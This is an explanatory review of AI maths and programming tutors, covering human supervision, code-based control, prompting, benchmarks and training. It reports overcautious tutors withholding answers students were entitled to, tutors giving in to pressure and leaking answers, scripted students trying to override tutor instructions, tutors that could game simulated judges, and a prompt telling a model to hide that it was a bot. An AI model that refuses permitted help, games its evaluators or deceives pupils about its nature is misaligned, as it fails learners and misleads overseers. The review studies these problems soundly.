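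Year-end maths tests showed no effect, but the trial was unlikely to produce a measurable one because it lasted only seven weeks and most pupils had few sessions with a tutor who had the tool. Wang and colleagues use the usual relation between exit tickets and test scores to project a tiny gain of 0.024 standard deviations from a full year, and they estimate that detecting it would take about 16,000 pupils. But the tool costs only about $20 per tutor per year.

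Tutor CoPilot makes existing tutors somewhat better and doesn't change how many tutors a school needs. It is a cheap improvement with little added risk for districts that already pay for human tutoring, but it doesn't help pupils who have no tutor.

### How many pupils one tutor can supervise

A common objection to supervision is that it keeps most of the cost that AI was supposed to remove. The Google and Eedi team ran a small test of this after their trial. Six tutors played pupils and opened a new chat every minute, while six others answered them until they pressed a "HELP" button or left a chat idle for more than a minute. Tutors working alone could manage 2.3 chats at once on average, and with LearnLM drafting they could manage 3.5. But the supervised chats took longer, 5.1 minutes against 3.9, so the number of sessions per hour rose by much less:

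Human alone: 60 ÷ 3.9 × 2.3 ≈ 35.4

Supervising LearnLM: 60 ÷ 5.1 × 3.5 ≈ 41.2

That is a gain of 16%, so a service that now employs 100 tutors would still need 86. The estimated cost of a session fell from about £1.00 to £0.86, including less than half a penny for the model. McKee and colleagues treat these figures as indicative only, and rightly, because the "pupils" were colleagues and the test pushed each tutor to the point of giving up. A tutor probably could not keep up 3.5 chats at once all day.

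Even at that rate, the New York example would still need more than 10,000 tutors, down from 36,000 for one-to-one sessions. And 3.5 pupils is slightly fewer than the four that the National Student Support Accelerator lets a human tutor teach together without AI, though pupils in a group share the tutor's attention, while each pupil using the AI has a separate conversation. A tutoring company with paying schools, or a programme for the pupils who are furthest behind, can afford to supervise every message, but this approach will not provide a tutor for every child. Dropping the supervisor would cut the cost per session more than 200-fold, so suppliers will be under constant pressure to do it.

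### Whether reviewers keep reading

The other main objection is that a tutor who approves three drafts out of four may stop reading them properly. People who monitor a reliable machine get worse at noticing when it fails, a problem that psychologists call automation complacency and have long studied in pilots and control-room operators. The pace of the work makes it worse. A typical supervised session in the Eedi trial had about eight turns. At 41.2 sessions an hour, a tutor would have a draft to check every 11 seconds, or every 22 seconds if half of those turns were the pupil's. In that time the tutor has to recall which of three or four pupils is writing, read the message and check the maths.

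Errors were also rare, and it is hard to stay alert for rare events. The average tutor saw about 213 drafts over the seven weeks, and since there were five known errors, at least 12 of the 17 tutors never dealt with one.

These tutors seem to have stayed alert. They changed one draft in four, and one of them noticed a single wrong digit in the question about common factors. But many of their changes were to drafts that asked one question too many or overused emojis. A better model would need fewer of these corrections, and if tutors had to change only one draft in fifty, they would be less likely to spot the errors that remained.

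Nobody rechecked the approved drafts in the trial, so we don't know how often tutors missed an error. A supplier could measure this by planting errors in some drafts and stopping those drafts from reaching pupils if tutors approve them. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-ray scans to test screeners. Qualified teachers would surely catch more than the 15% or so of planted errors that learners reported in the study by Li and colleagues, but the value of supervision depends on how many more. In the earlier example of 200,000 wrong replies a week, reviewers would let 20,000 through if they caught 90% of the errors and 100,000 if they caught half.

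Tutor CoPilot is less exposed to this problem because its tutors must ask for help and then choose between suggestions, and in most sessions they wrote everything themselves. A tired tutor could still pick the first suggestion every time.

### Calling a person only when a chat goes wrong

Supporters of supervision answer both objections by proposing that a person step in according to risk. Eedi plans to move from a "human-in-the-loop", who checks every message, to a "human-on-the-loop". The model would then answer pupils directly, and the software would alert a moderator when a conversation went off track. Warning signs might include several wrong answers in a row, rude or distressed language, or a pupil asking to leave. The moderator would read the chat and take over if necessary. If one chat in twenty raised an alert and each alert took five minutes (invented figures), one moderator could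 cover 240 chats an hour instead of 41. Most of the chats the moderator read would need attention, which should help with complacency.

The drawback is that the moderator steps in only after the pupil has read the message, and only if something in the chat reveals the problem. Pupils' frustration usually shows in the chat, so alerts could probably replace many of the pacing edits. Pupils will also often object when the model misreads a correct choice. But a pupil who receives a clear, friendly and wrong explanation of how to divide fractions has no reason to complain, so alerts work least well for the errors that pupils are least likely to catch. Reviewers could also read a random sample of the chats that raised no alert, which would show how common such errors are, though too late to help the pupils in the sample. A supplier could also hold back certain kinds of message, such as a final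 explanation, until a person has approved them.

Evidence about tutors who review every message doesn't apply to tutors who step in only when alerted. The National Student Support Accelerator defines its middle category as AI tutoring in which a human "intervenes when prompted", but it cites as evidence the Eedi trial, in which tutors reviewed every message without waiting for a prompt. Eedi's *Launched* describes a larger 2026 trial in which a tutor again reviews every message, so that trial won't test alerts either. A fair test would randomly assign pupils to full review or to alerts, and have independent teachers check a sample of chats from each group for errors.

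Human review also affects whether what pupils are told is true. In the 2025 trial, LearnLM's instructions gave it a human first name, told it not to reveal that it was a bot, and suggested reminding rude pupils that they were "speaking to a real person". That reminder was roughly true, because the pupils had agreed to take part knowing that their tutors might use AI, and a teacher reviewed each message. It would be false if the model sent it to a pupil without a teacher's review.

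## The case for placing the model inside a conventional tutor

A teacher who checks every message costs nearly as much as a teacher who writes them. Many researchers who build tutoring systems would therefore give most of the supervision to ordinary software. In their designs, the software picks the problem, sets the level of help and decides when the pupil may see the answer, and the language model only puts these decisions into words. Developers can also train the model to limit its help, but these researchers want a safeguard that still works when the training fails. Rules written in code always give the same decision for the same input, so a developer can test them before release.

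Part of the case for this design is the record of older tutoring systems. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) cites several meta-analyses that found benefits from them. It adds that a research centre that reviews educational products has certified MATHia, the successor to the Pittsburgh algebra tutor, as having strong evidence of improving learning. However, these results come from complete systems with human-written hints, and may not hold when a language model talks to the student instead.

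Language models also seem to be poor at tracking what a learner knows. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) took 75 moments from an equation-solving tutor and asked three models what a human helper should say next. They removed one piece of information at a time, such as the student's wrong steps or the skill involved. A model that used the information should have changed its advice. Only one of 15 comparisons showed a significant change, when they removed the wrong steps from Llama3-70B's input, and about one comparison in 20 would show such a change by chance. The models date from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

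### One message, step by step

In February 2026, Vanacore, Closser and colleagues published the fullest plan for combining the two technologies, *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors*. They would keep the older systems' two loops, learner models, maps of which skills depend on which, and detectors of frustration and guessing. The language model would supply new practice material and open-ended conversation, including questions about how a pupil reached an answer. They illustrate the proposal with a worked example and say that such hybrid methods still need validation.

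If a pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 types "Is x = 2?", the conventional tutoring software puts 2 into the equation, gets 11 instead of 20, and records an error. If the pupil writes "I think it might be two", a language model can pick out the number, but the software still does the arithmetic.

The software then updates the learner model. With the values used earlier, the wrong answer lowers the estimate for this skill from 0.40 to about 0.17. The same values give the probability that the pupil knew the skill and merely slipped:

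P(slipped, given a wrong answer) = P(knows) × slip ÷ [P(knows) × slip + (1 − P(knows)) × (1 − guess)]

For this pupil it is about 8%. For a pupil whose estimate stood at 0.95 before the same mistake, it is 70%.

In the plan from Vanacore and colleagues, the software uses these probabilities to choose the next teaching move. A pupil who probably slipped gets a light nudge, such as "You're very close — what would you change?" A pupil who probably lacks the skill gets a few questions about how they got 2, and the software uses the replies to estimate which misconceptions are likely. If several are likely, it gives a worked example and a closely guided parallel problem. If the pupil lacks something more basic, it can teach that before returning to the equation.

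*From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (Kadir, 2026) presents a prototype that settles conflicts between rules by a fixed order of priority. One module may propose a full hint, but a higher-ranking module blocks it if the pupil has not yet attempted the problem. Our pupil has made an attempt, so a small hint can go ahead. The language model receives that decision, a few facts about the pupil and an instruction not to change the decision. It might write, "Try your answer in the equation. What does the left side come to?"

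Some designs then check the draft before the pupil sees it. If the draft fails, the model tries again or the software sends a stock message instead. These checks are hard to get right. A check that rejects any draft containing the answer, 5, would also reject a good hint such as "What could you do about the + 5?", while one that looks only for "x = 5" would miss "x is the number of fingers on one hand".

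Kadir compared the prototype with the same language model working alone, using 2,400 simulated sessions. The prototype followed its teaching rules every time, while the model alone followed them 62.4% of the time. The perfect score mostly confirms that the code ran as written, since the code cannot choose a hint before an attempt. Six educators and education researchers compared 24 pairs of dialogues and preferred the prototype in 91.7% of their judgements. But the simulated students gained more mastery from the model alone (0.70 against 0.40), which gave 6.8 hints per dialogue, compared with 0.44 for the prototype. Kadir attributes the larger gain to excessive help and argues that the gain would not last. That may be right, but showing it would require a delayed test with real students.

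### GPT-4 inside AutoTutor's states

An earlier attempt borrowed its structure from AutoTutor, a family of tutors that hold typed conversations by following scripts. Pal Chowdhury, Zouhar and Sachan (2024), in *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models*, kept AutoTutor's sequence of four moves and had GPT-4 fill in the words. For the first step of 3x + 5 = 20, the sequence might run like this:

- **Pump:** "What should be the next step?"
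- **Hint:** "How much is 3x on its own?"
- **Prompt:** "You have to take 5 away from 20."
- **Assertion:** "3x is 15."

The tutor moves down the list only when the student fails to complete the step. GPT-4 worked out the solution steps in advance, and the software discarded any solution with a calculation error or the wrong final answer. It also rejected hints and prompts that contained the result of the step.

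The team compared this tutor with GPT-4 given a plain instruction to lead the student to the answer without revealing it. Another language model played the student. On 180 easy word problems, both tutors did almost perfectly. On 45 harder ones, the structured tutor got the simulated student to the right answer every time, while plain GPT-4 did so 82% of the time. Neither gave the answer away. In all eight of its failures, plain GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct, although its instructions included the right one. The structure therefore helped only with marking answers. A current model would probably accept far fewer wrong answers, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest.

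A second version stored all its messages in advance so that people could read them before release. It marked answers by looking for the expected number, which failed when a student worked out 60 cups of chicken feed per meal and then gave 180 as the amount for a day. The expected number was 60, so the tutor replied that 60 was correct. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues decided not to try either version, or plain GPT-4, on real students until they had improved them substantially.

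### A supervisor that ignores the student's pleas

*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, August 2026) describes a newer design for two undergraduate programming courses. The tutor has eight levels of help, ranging from encouragement to the full solution. The levels in between include a leading question and a worked example of a different problem. On every turn, ordinary code sets the highest level the tutor may use, based on stored records such as the student's mastery of the topic and whether an exam is in progress. The code never reads the student's messages, so a student can't get the full solution by arguing for it. Weaker students are allowed more help than stronger ones, who have to work more out for themselves.

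A language model drafts the reply within that ceiling, and a program removes any solution code. On risky turns, a second model, which also doesn't see the student's message, compares the draft with the ceiling. If it flags the draft, the first model rewrites it once. If the rewrite still contains forbidden code, the student gets a stock pointer.

Pisan tested the tutor with scripted students: one who was honest but stuck, and others who demanded the code, falsely claimed a teaching assistant's permission or tried to override the tutor's instructions. In the first run, the checking model sent back 43% of the replies to honest requests. The model that scored the test had no access to the sources the tutor had used, so it rated only 54% of replies under pressure as within the ceiling, when the true figure was about 77%. By the final run, the checking model sent back none of the replies to honest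 requests, and all replies under pressure were rated as within the ceiling.

The fixes made during development may be more useful to other developers than the final scores. The limit on help for students with high mastery was so low that any real help with faulty code broke the rules, so Pisan raised it for students who showed their code. An instruction to base every claim about the course on the course materials led the model to invent citations when the search found nothing relevant. When the rules forbade code, the model described the exact bug in plain words, which gave away as much as code would have.

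Each run covered only about two dozen scripted turns. Even with no failures in 24 turns, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. Pisan also kept fixing the tutor and retesting it on the same scripts, so the final run shows that the known faults were gone but not how the tutor would handle new requests. No students took part, and the tests did not measure learning. Pisan plans a trial in which students take a test without the tutor two weeks after the teaching.

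### Evidence from students

The best evidence that software outside the language model should make some of the decisions comes from a five-month Python course in Taipei. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues gave 770 high-school students the same chatbot. For a random half, separate software chose the difficulty of each practice problem, while the others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. Beginners gained about 0.22, and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

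According to The Hechinger Report, the students with personalised problems practised for about an hour per module, at least twice as long as the others. The researchers see this as greater engagement, and the extra practice probably accounts for much of the gain. The trial compared adaptive software with a fixed problem order, so it didn't test whether software picks problems better than a language model would.

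Chung and colleagues used a language model not only to phrase replies but also to judge how many attempts were serious and how good the chats were. They fed those judgements into a new learner model. Classic knowledge tracing counts only right and wrong answers, and students rarely get a program right on the first attempt, so it would have estimated that no one was learning. A rule that limited the language model to wording replies would have prevented it from making these judgements.

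A lighter form of control may be enough for some purposes. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested a tutor with two fixed rules. The model could help only after the learner had attempted the problem, and it had to give the answer if six replies had not led the learner there. It chose its own questions in between. In an experiment with 400 adults, people who used this tutor did 0.24 standard deviations better on the kinds of problem they had practised than people who read explanations. They did no better on the two other test problems, and their practice took nearly twice as long. Everyone had to attempt the problem first, so the experiment didn't test the effect of requiring an attempt.

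*StudentBench* (2026) is evidence against the need for much outside control. Its AI tutors ran on two prompts, chose what to teach and wrote their own practice problems. Students preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, learned as much from them as from human tutors. The researchers still expect more software around the model to improve the results. GRE students also have a reason to learn the material, whereas a 13-year-old with homework due tomorrow may just want the answer, so rules about disclosing answers matter more for that pupil.

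### The price of constraint

Controlling a language model from outside brings back some of the work of writing a tutor by hand, which language models were supposed to remove. Pisan's two courses needed 136 linked learning goals, a collection drawn from several hundred lecture transcripts, and more than 500 automatic tests. In Taipei, a language model wrote 40 practice problems for each of ten modules, but teaching assistants had to check every one.

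Checking hints is usually quicker than writing them, but it still takes an expert. Vanacore and colleagues cite a study in which experts rejected 25% to 47% of GPT-3.5's hints, depending on the topic. In another, GPT-4 reviewed its own hints and rejected 14%, and human reviewers then found no further errors. Automatic review may work well for school maths, but *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) reports that model-written hints for logic proofs were only 75% accurate.

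Software programmed with only certain routes to an answer may also reject good reasoning. A pupil could begin 3x + 5 = 20 by dividing everything by 3, which is awkward but valid. A program can accept this step by testing whether the new equation has the same solution as the old one, but there is no such test in history. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues sketch a tutor that asks for four causes of the First World War and looks for key terms from a list of six. A pupil who named the rigid railway timetables for mobilising armies, a cause some historians stress, would get no credit for it.

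The replies can also become stiff. In the 2024 tutor's stored-message version, every hint began "Tell me this instead:", and human raters judged almost a third of the hints redundant because the student had just proposed that step. Letting GPT-4 write hints during the conversation reduced the redundant ones to 12 out of 88, but the tutor still couldn't handle a student who solved two steps at once.

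Stricter checks make this worse. In a test reported in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026), a strict output check removed all 181 flagged answer leaks but replaced 581 of 599 replies. A pupil using that tutor would mostly read stock messages, much as in the older systems. Pisan counts wrongly blocked help as a failure because students who get too little help will go back to an ordinary chatbot that gives them the answer. Schools should therefore ask suppliers how often their checks spoil a good reply as well as how many leaks get through, since a tutor that sent only stock hints would leak no answers.

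### Where the four views part

People who favour wide use, waiting, human tutors or software control mostly agree that a tutor should teach and not just give answers. They disagree about whether instructions to the model are enough to control how it teaches, or whether that takes rules in code or a person. They also disagree about correctness, especially in subjects such as history, where software cannot check an answer. When judging learning, those who favour wide use tend to compare an AI tutor with no tutor, while those who favour human tutoring compare it with a good teacher, so the same result can encourage the first group and disappoint the second.

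Child safety raises separate problems, because limiting hints does not help a pupil who tells the tutor about trouble at home. Software control also depends on detailed records of each pupil's mistakes, which conflicts with the OECD's condition of "no long-term memory". The remaining dispute is over how much evidence a tutor needs before a school gives it to pupils, and whether the supplier, the school or the government should have to produce it.

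## Can the tutor be made to follow a teaching strategy?

Most language-model tutors get their teaching strategy from a prompt, a written instruction that the student never sees. *Learning to Prompt* (2026), a study of high-school tutoring, uses a typical prompt as its baseline, which tells the model to "NEVER reveal the direct answer" and to guide the student with targeted questions. If such instructions worked reliably, schools would have less need for teachers to check each message or for rules enforced in code.

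Language-model tutors often fail to follow a teaching strategy. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) had language models tutor a simulated student on 500 maths problems. GPT-4o, prompted to behave like a tutor, gave away the solution in 35% of the conversations. In the Qwen2.5 family of open models, the version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did so in 29% and the version with 72 billion in 61%. A larger model can solve more of the problems, so it probably has more answers to give away.

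### Why a helpful model gives the answer

*Towards the Pedagogical Steering of Large Language Models for Tutoring* (Puech, Macina and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the way developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of replies, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Somebody who asks for help with 3x + 5 = 20 will usually be happier with "x = 5" than with another question. Over many comparisons, the model becomes better at satisfying the person who asks. A tutor should aim to improve what the pupil can do afterwards, which may require a less satisfying reply now.

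A prompt does not change the model's training. It adds a few sentences to the text from which the model generates its reply, and those sentences make up a smaller share of that text as the conversation grows. A prompt such as "Be Socratic" also leaves most of the strategy unstated. A new teacher given only that instruction would not know how many questions to ask, what to do after a third wrong answer, or when to stop.

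A tutor can also follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that some of their models gave away answers in fragments such as "2+3=?", despite instructions not to. In the running example, asking "What is 15 ÷ 3?" doesn't state that x is 5, but it leaves the pupil only the division to do.

According to a survey by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, researchers have recently moved from generic Socratic prompts to explicit teaching moves, plans and settings, which they can inspect and score separately.

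### Four ways to lose the strategy

Answer leakage may not be the most common fault, though it gets the most attention, partly because it is easy to count. *FairTutor* (2026) describes a system that saves money by sending some questions to a cheap model and others to an expensive one. In 50 test questions, the cheap model used alone leaked the answer 7 times and gave weak scaffolding 18 times. The expensive model also leaked answers. Scaffolding is help that lets a learner take the next step alone, and a good tutor withdraws it as the learner's skill grows.

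A tutor can also stop following its strategy over a long conversation. It might start by giving good hints but be explaining every step ten messages later. Adak and colleagues cite work on Spanish tutors that drifted from the language level their prompts had set. A test that scores one reply at a time cannot detect this drift.

Asking too many questions is the opposite fault to leakage. A pupil who has found x = 5 and explained why gains little from explaining it again. Excessive questioning was the main reason teachers changed LearnLM's drafts in the Eedi trial.

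Finally, a tutor may follow a reasonable strategy but ignore what the student needs. It might give the same hint to a student who made a careless mistake and to one who has never solved an equation. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of language-model tutoring and found an explicit teaching policy in 62 of them. Only 20 estimated what the learner knew, and 14 of those used the estimate to choose the next action.

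Fixing one fault can make another worse. A low leakage rate is of little value if the tutor also withholds help that a stuck pupil needs, which is also a risk with strict output checks.

### What SAFETUTORS measured

Hazra and colleagues published the broadest test of these failures in March 2026. *SAFETUTORS* covers 11 kinds of harm in maths, physics and chemistry, including doing the pupil's thinking, giving false information and encouraging dependence on the tutor. It has 3,135 single exchanges and 2,820 dialogues of five to eight turns. Each dialogue opens with a legitimate problem, then the pupil's messages push the tutor step by step towards one kind of harm. The researchers tested ten open models and GPT-5 mini. Three language models acting as judges voted on whether each result was harmful.

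The paper's abstract reports that "pedagogical failures" rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in dialogues, but these figures are for only one of the 11 categories, the learner's relationship with the tutor. That category covers trusting the tutor too much, losing independence and becoming emotionally attached. Average harm across all the categories rose much less, by about 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in maths.

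Even the smaller rise is hard to interpret, because the single exchanges and the dialogues contain different items. Harm from false or misleading information fell from 60.5% in the single exchanges to 11.9% in the dialogues. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the extra context in a dialogue helps models stay accurate. That may explain part of the fall, but a drop of almost 49 points suggests that the dialogues also gave the models fewer chances to say something false. Differences between the items could also have inflated the rise in other categories.

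Dialogues in this test also become more manipulative as they get longer, so the results cannot show whether a tutor lost its strategy over a long conversation or gave in to pressure. A better comparison would start two conversations with the same problem, continue one normally and the other with growing pressure, and score both after the same number of turns.

The researchers wrote every item to provoke a failure and kept only those that GPT-5.2 judged unsafe, so a harm rate of 78% doesn't mean that 78% of ordinary tutoring chats go wrong. On a narrower measure, Qwen2.5-72B gave away the answer in 38% of the single chemistry exchanges, and the most cautious models did so in about 15%.

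Most of the models date from 2023 or 2024. The exception is GPT-5 mini, which the average rises of 6 to 11 points exclude. A simple average of its published scores gives a harm rate of about a third in single exchanges, roughly half that of most of the older models, but about three quarters in dialogues. A newer model can evidently look much safer in a one-message test and lose that advantage when a student keeps pushing. However, this is only one small model, and its two rates come from different test items.

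Using a larger model did not reliably help either. In single exchanges, the largest Qwen2.5 model did better than the 7-billion-parameter version on 17 of 33 combinations of subject and harm, worse on 14 and the same on two.

### When giving the answer is safe

*SAFETUTORS* calls the reply "No, x = 5" unsafe for the student in its example. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, make safety depend on who is asking. They draw a map of concepts in which arrows run from each concept to those that build on it. For a question q, Req(q) is the set of concepts needed to solve it, including all their prerequisites, and s is the set the student has mastered. The tutor may give a direct answer only if

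Req(q) ⊆ s

Before the tutor gives an answer, the student must already have mastered everything the question requires. For 3x + 5 = 20, that includes subtracting the same number from both sides and dividing both sides by the same number. A student who can divide but not subtract should get help with subtraction. If a student can do both and only wants to check an answer, the tutor can give it. A tutor that insists on asking questions instead is unhelpful.

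*SHAPE* contains 9,087 pairs of a student and a linear algebra question. The table gives results for five of the models. The last column shows the worse result from two tests in which the student's message also pressed for the answer.

| Model | Withheld the answer when it should | Gave the answer when it could | Withheld the answer under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 100% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 99% | 24% |
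| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 18% | 12% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite withheld the answer from nearly everyone, including four out of five students who were entitled to it. Without the second column, it would look like the best tutor when nobody is pressing it for the answer. GPT-5 did best overall, but an agent powered by GPT-5 helped grade the replies, which could have favoured it. However, whether a reply contains the solution is fairly objective, and the researchers also checked by hand.

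Every model in the table did worse under pressure, and most did much worse. Zhao and colleagues think this happens because ordinary safety training teaches models to refuse dangerous content, and the solution to an algebra problem isn't dangerous. A model that reliably refuses criminal requests can therefore still give in to a student who wants the solution. When separate software compared the student's mastery with the question before the model replied, Claude Opus 4.5's result under pressure rose from 24% to 92%.

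The definition is clear enough to test but too strict to be a complete rule for tutors. It treats each concept as either mastered or not, whereas the learner model described earlier might put a skill at 0.78 after one correct answer. It also ignores effort, so a pupil could never see the full solution, even after six failed attempts. *SHAPE* also gives the tutor information about what each student knows, which a real tutor has to estimate.

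### Comparing models with teachers' decisions

Experienced teachers could also judge what a pupil needs at a particular moment. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues based a test called TutorMoments on such judgements. They collected 462 transcripts of online tutoring, nearly all in maths, with pupils in grades 2 to 7. Teachers marked 1,536 moments in 122 of the transcripts and described what each one called for. The pupil needed scaffolding in 738 of these moments, and in 260 the pupil was ready for something harder, such as explaining a correct answer or trying a variation alone.

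The researchers then stopped each transcript at the marked moment and let a language model take over as tutor for three messages, with another model playing the pupil. When the prompt said little more than to draw on knowledge of great tutoring, the models often gave too much help and rarely asked the pupil for more. A prompt that explained the balance between support and challenge improved the results substantially, but the models still differed widely, and their replies relied on a fairly narrow set of moves.

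This result is more encouraging about prompting than the leakage results, since part of the problem seems to be that developers don't tell the model what good teaching requires. But the longer prompt also described what the test would reward, which may have inflated the scores. The simulated pupils also learned more easily than real pupils do, and three tutor messages are too few to show whether a tutor would follow a strategy for a whole lesson.

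*SAFETUTORS* became available in March 2026, *SHAPE* in April and TutorMoments by August, so none of them covers the models released in the last months of the year. Those later models may well follow a detailed prompt more closely, but the results for GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.5 are good reasons to test this in long conversations and under pressure before relying on it.

### Training on the student's next answer

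Developers who can change the model itself can reward teaching in place of satisfaction. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, collected four possible replies for each tutor turn, one from a human and three from language models. Each reply received a score:

score = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r

Here y is the probability, predicted by a separate model, that the student's next answer will be correct, and r is GPT-4o's rating of the teaching, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight λ was 0.5, so y and r counted equally.

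One of their examples concerns a woman who buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen. The student forgets to subtract the cost. The human tutor pointed out that the strawberries had cost money and told the student to try again, which received y = 0.33 and a rating of 4 out of 10. GPT-4o worked out the profit per half dozen itself and received 0.59 and 10 out of 10. If ratings are simply divided by ten, the scores are:

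H: 0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.37

GPT-4o: 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 1.0 ≈ 0.80

Whenever two replies differed by more than 0.1, the higher-scoring one became the preferred reply in a training pair. Scarlatos and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by direct preference optimisation, which minimises this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w) ÷ π₀(w)) − log(π(l) ÷ π₀(l))])

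The preferred reply is w and the rejected one is l. π is the probability the model in training gives a reply, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the model makes w more likely and l less likely than the frozen copy does. A small β lets the model move further from that copy, and the researchers set it to 0.1.

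The trained model's replies had a 0.65 predicted chance of leading to a correct answer, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. GPT-4o rated the trained model's teaching about as highly as its own. In a problem about strawberries, the trained model asked, "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?" This gives the student a manageable step, and the predicted chance of a correct answer was 0.84.

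The strawberry example also shows a weakness in the method. The easiest way for a tutor to get a correct next answer is to ask an easier question, and it could keep simplifying until it asks "What is 15 ÷ 3?" The teaching rating should prevent that, but GPT-4o gave itself 10 out of 10 for a reply that the researchers themselves thought supplied half of the solution. Two university students compared 50 sets of replies and preferred the trained model on average, but their rankings of which reply would lead to a correct answer hardly agreed (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement). No real students used the tutor, so the 0.65 is a prediction about simulated students.

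### A penalty for leaking the answer

Scoring one reply at a time cannot show whether a whole conversation worked. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Their tutor, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, held eight complete conversations with a simulated student on each problem. Each conversation earned one reward at the end:

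reward = solve rate − λ × (1 if a judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

The solve rate is the share of the student's final answers that are correct after the conversation. Model judges reject a conversation if the tutor leaks the answer or teaches badly in other ways. In this formula, λ is the size of the penalty.

In an invented example, a tutor and a student have two conversations about 3x + 5 = 20, and the student attempts the problem eight times after each. In the first conversation, the tutor says that x is 5. The student then gets all eight attempts right, but the judges reject the conversation. In the second, the tutor gives hints, the student gets five right, and the judges accept it.

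| Penalty λ | Reward for telling | Reward for hinting | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.625 | telling |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 | telling |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | hinting |
| 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.625 | hinting |

The two are equal at λ = 0.375, which is the difference between their solve rates. If the penalty is above 1, telling always earns a negative reward, which is worse than the reward for a conversation that the judges accept but after which the student gets nothing right. Training would then teach the tutor never to tell, even when a student has run out of other ways forward.

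The real results followed the same general pattern. The solve-rate gain is the percentage-point increase in the simulated student's success rate from before the conversation to after it.

| Tutor | Solve-rate gain | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
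| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with a tutor prompt | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

On the 500 test problems, raising λ from 0 to 0.75 led to about 395 fewer leaks and about 55 fewer solved problems, or about seven leaks avoided for each problem lost. Raising it further to 1.5 prevented only 26 more leaks, and the tutor's students solved about 20 fewer problems. A λ of 0.75 therefore looks like a sensible setting, but the tutor leaked more at 1.0 than at 0.75, so some of the differences between neighbouring settings are probably noise.

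When the simulated student solves fewer problems, it has not always learned less. It answers with the conversation still in view, so it can copy any solution the tutor has given away, and copying probably accounts for much of the 36-point gain at λ = 0. The measure can also undervalue a patient tutor. LearnLM scored a gain of only 4.3 points here, but real pupils in the Eedi trial usually corrected their mistake after chatting with a supervised version of it. A simulated student may be worse at using a hint than a 13-year-old.

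Training a model to teach can make it worse at maths. When the researchers trained the same Qwen model to imitate conversations that the judges had accepted, its score on a set of harder maths problems fell by 9.4 points. With a version of reinforcement learning that used a stricter penalty, the score fell by only 1.8 points. On another test, however, the problem-solving accuracy of the tutor with λ = 0.75 fell from 87% to 79%.

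Both training methods depend on models to simulate students and judge the tutor. Adak and colleagues warn that a tutor can learn shortcuts that only work on one simulator, and that frequent scores are easy to train on but also easy to game. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a judge from a different model family for the final test, which reduces the risk that the tutor scores well only with the judge used in training. However, they used the same kind of simulated student throughout, and they recommend safeguards and user testing before anyone gives the tutor to real students.

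### Planning the conversation

Neither form of training gives a teacher an explicit plan to read or edit. Puech and colleagues keep the plan outside the model, in a graph of teaching intents such as asking for the next step or correcting a mistake. Their system, StratL, works through three steps after every student message. A language model labels the student's state, including the type of mistake, any request and any sign of emotion. The graph then uses those labels and the previous intents to select the next ones. Finally, the software assembles a short prompt for those intents, and GPT-4o writes the reply. In symbols:

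next intents = φ(previous intents, ψ(conversation, problem))

where ψ is the labelling step and φ is the graph. If the pupil types "Is x = 2?", ψ might report a reasoning mistake, and φ might select a hint. If the pupil reports x = 5 and shows understanding, φ would move to questions that deepen it. The model gets a fresh instruction on every turn, so the strategy no longer depends on one prompt from the start of the chat.

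Puech and colleagues tested StratL with 17 high-school students in Singapore, using a teaching method called productive failure. Students try several approaches to a difficult problem before anyone teaches them the standard one, so the tutor must not reveal the solution. StratL kept GPT-4o to this strategy without making its replies worse in other respects. The researchers cite a large average benefit from productive failure, 0.87 standard deviations over traditional teaching, but that figure comes from earlier research on the whole method, including the lesson afterwards, so it is not an estimate of the chatbot's effect.

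Like the fixed states in AutoTutor, the graph limits what the model does next, and an expert has to write it. If the labelling model labels a slip as a misunderstanding, the graph will select the wrong kind of help. Even when the graph selects the right kind, the model that writes the final reply can fail to follow its instruction.

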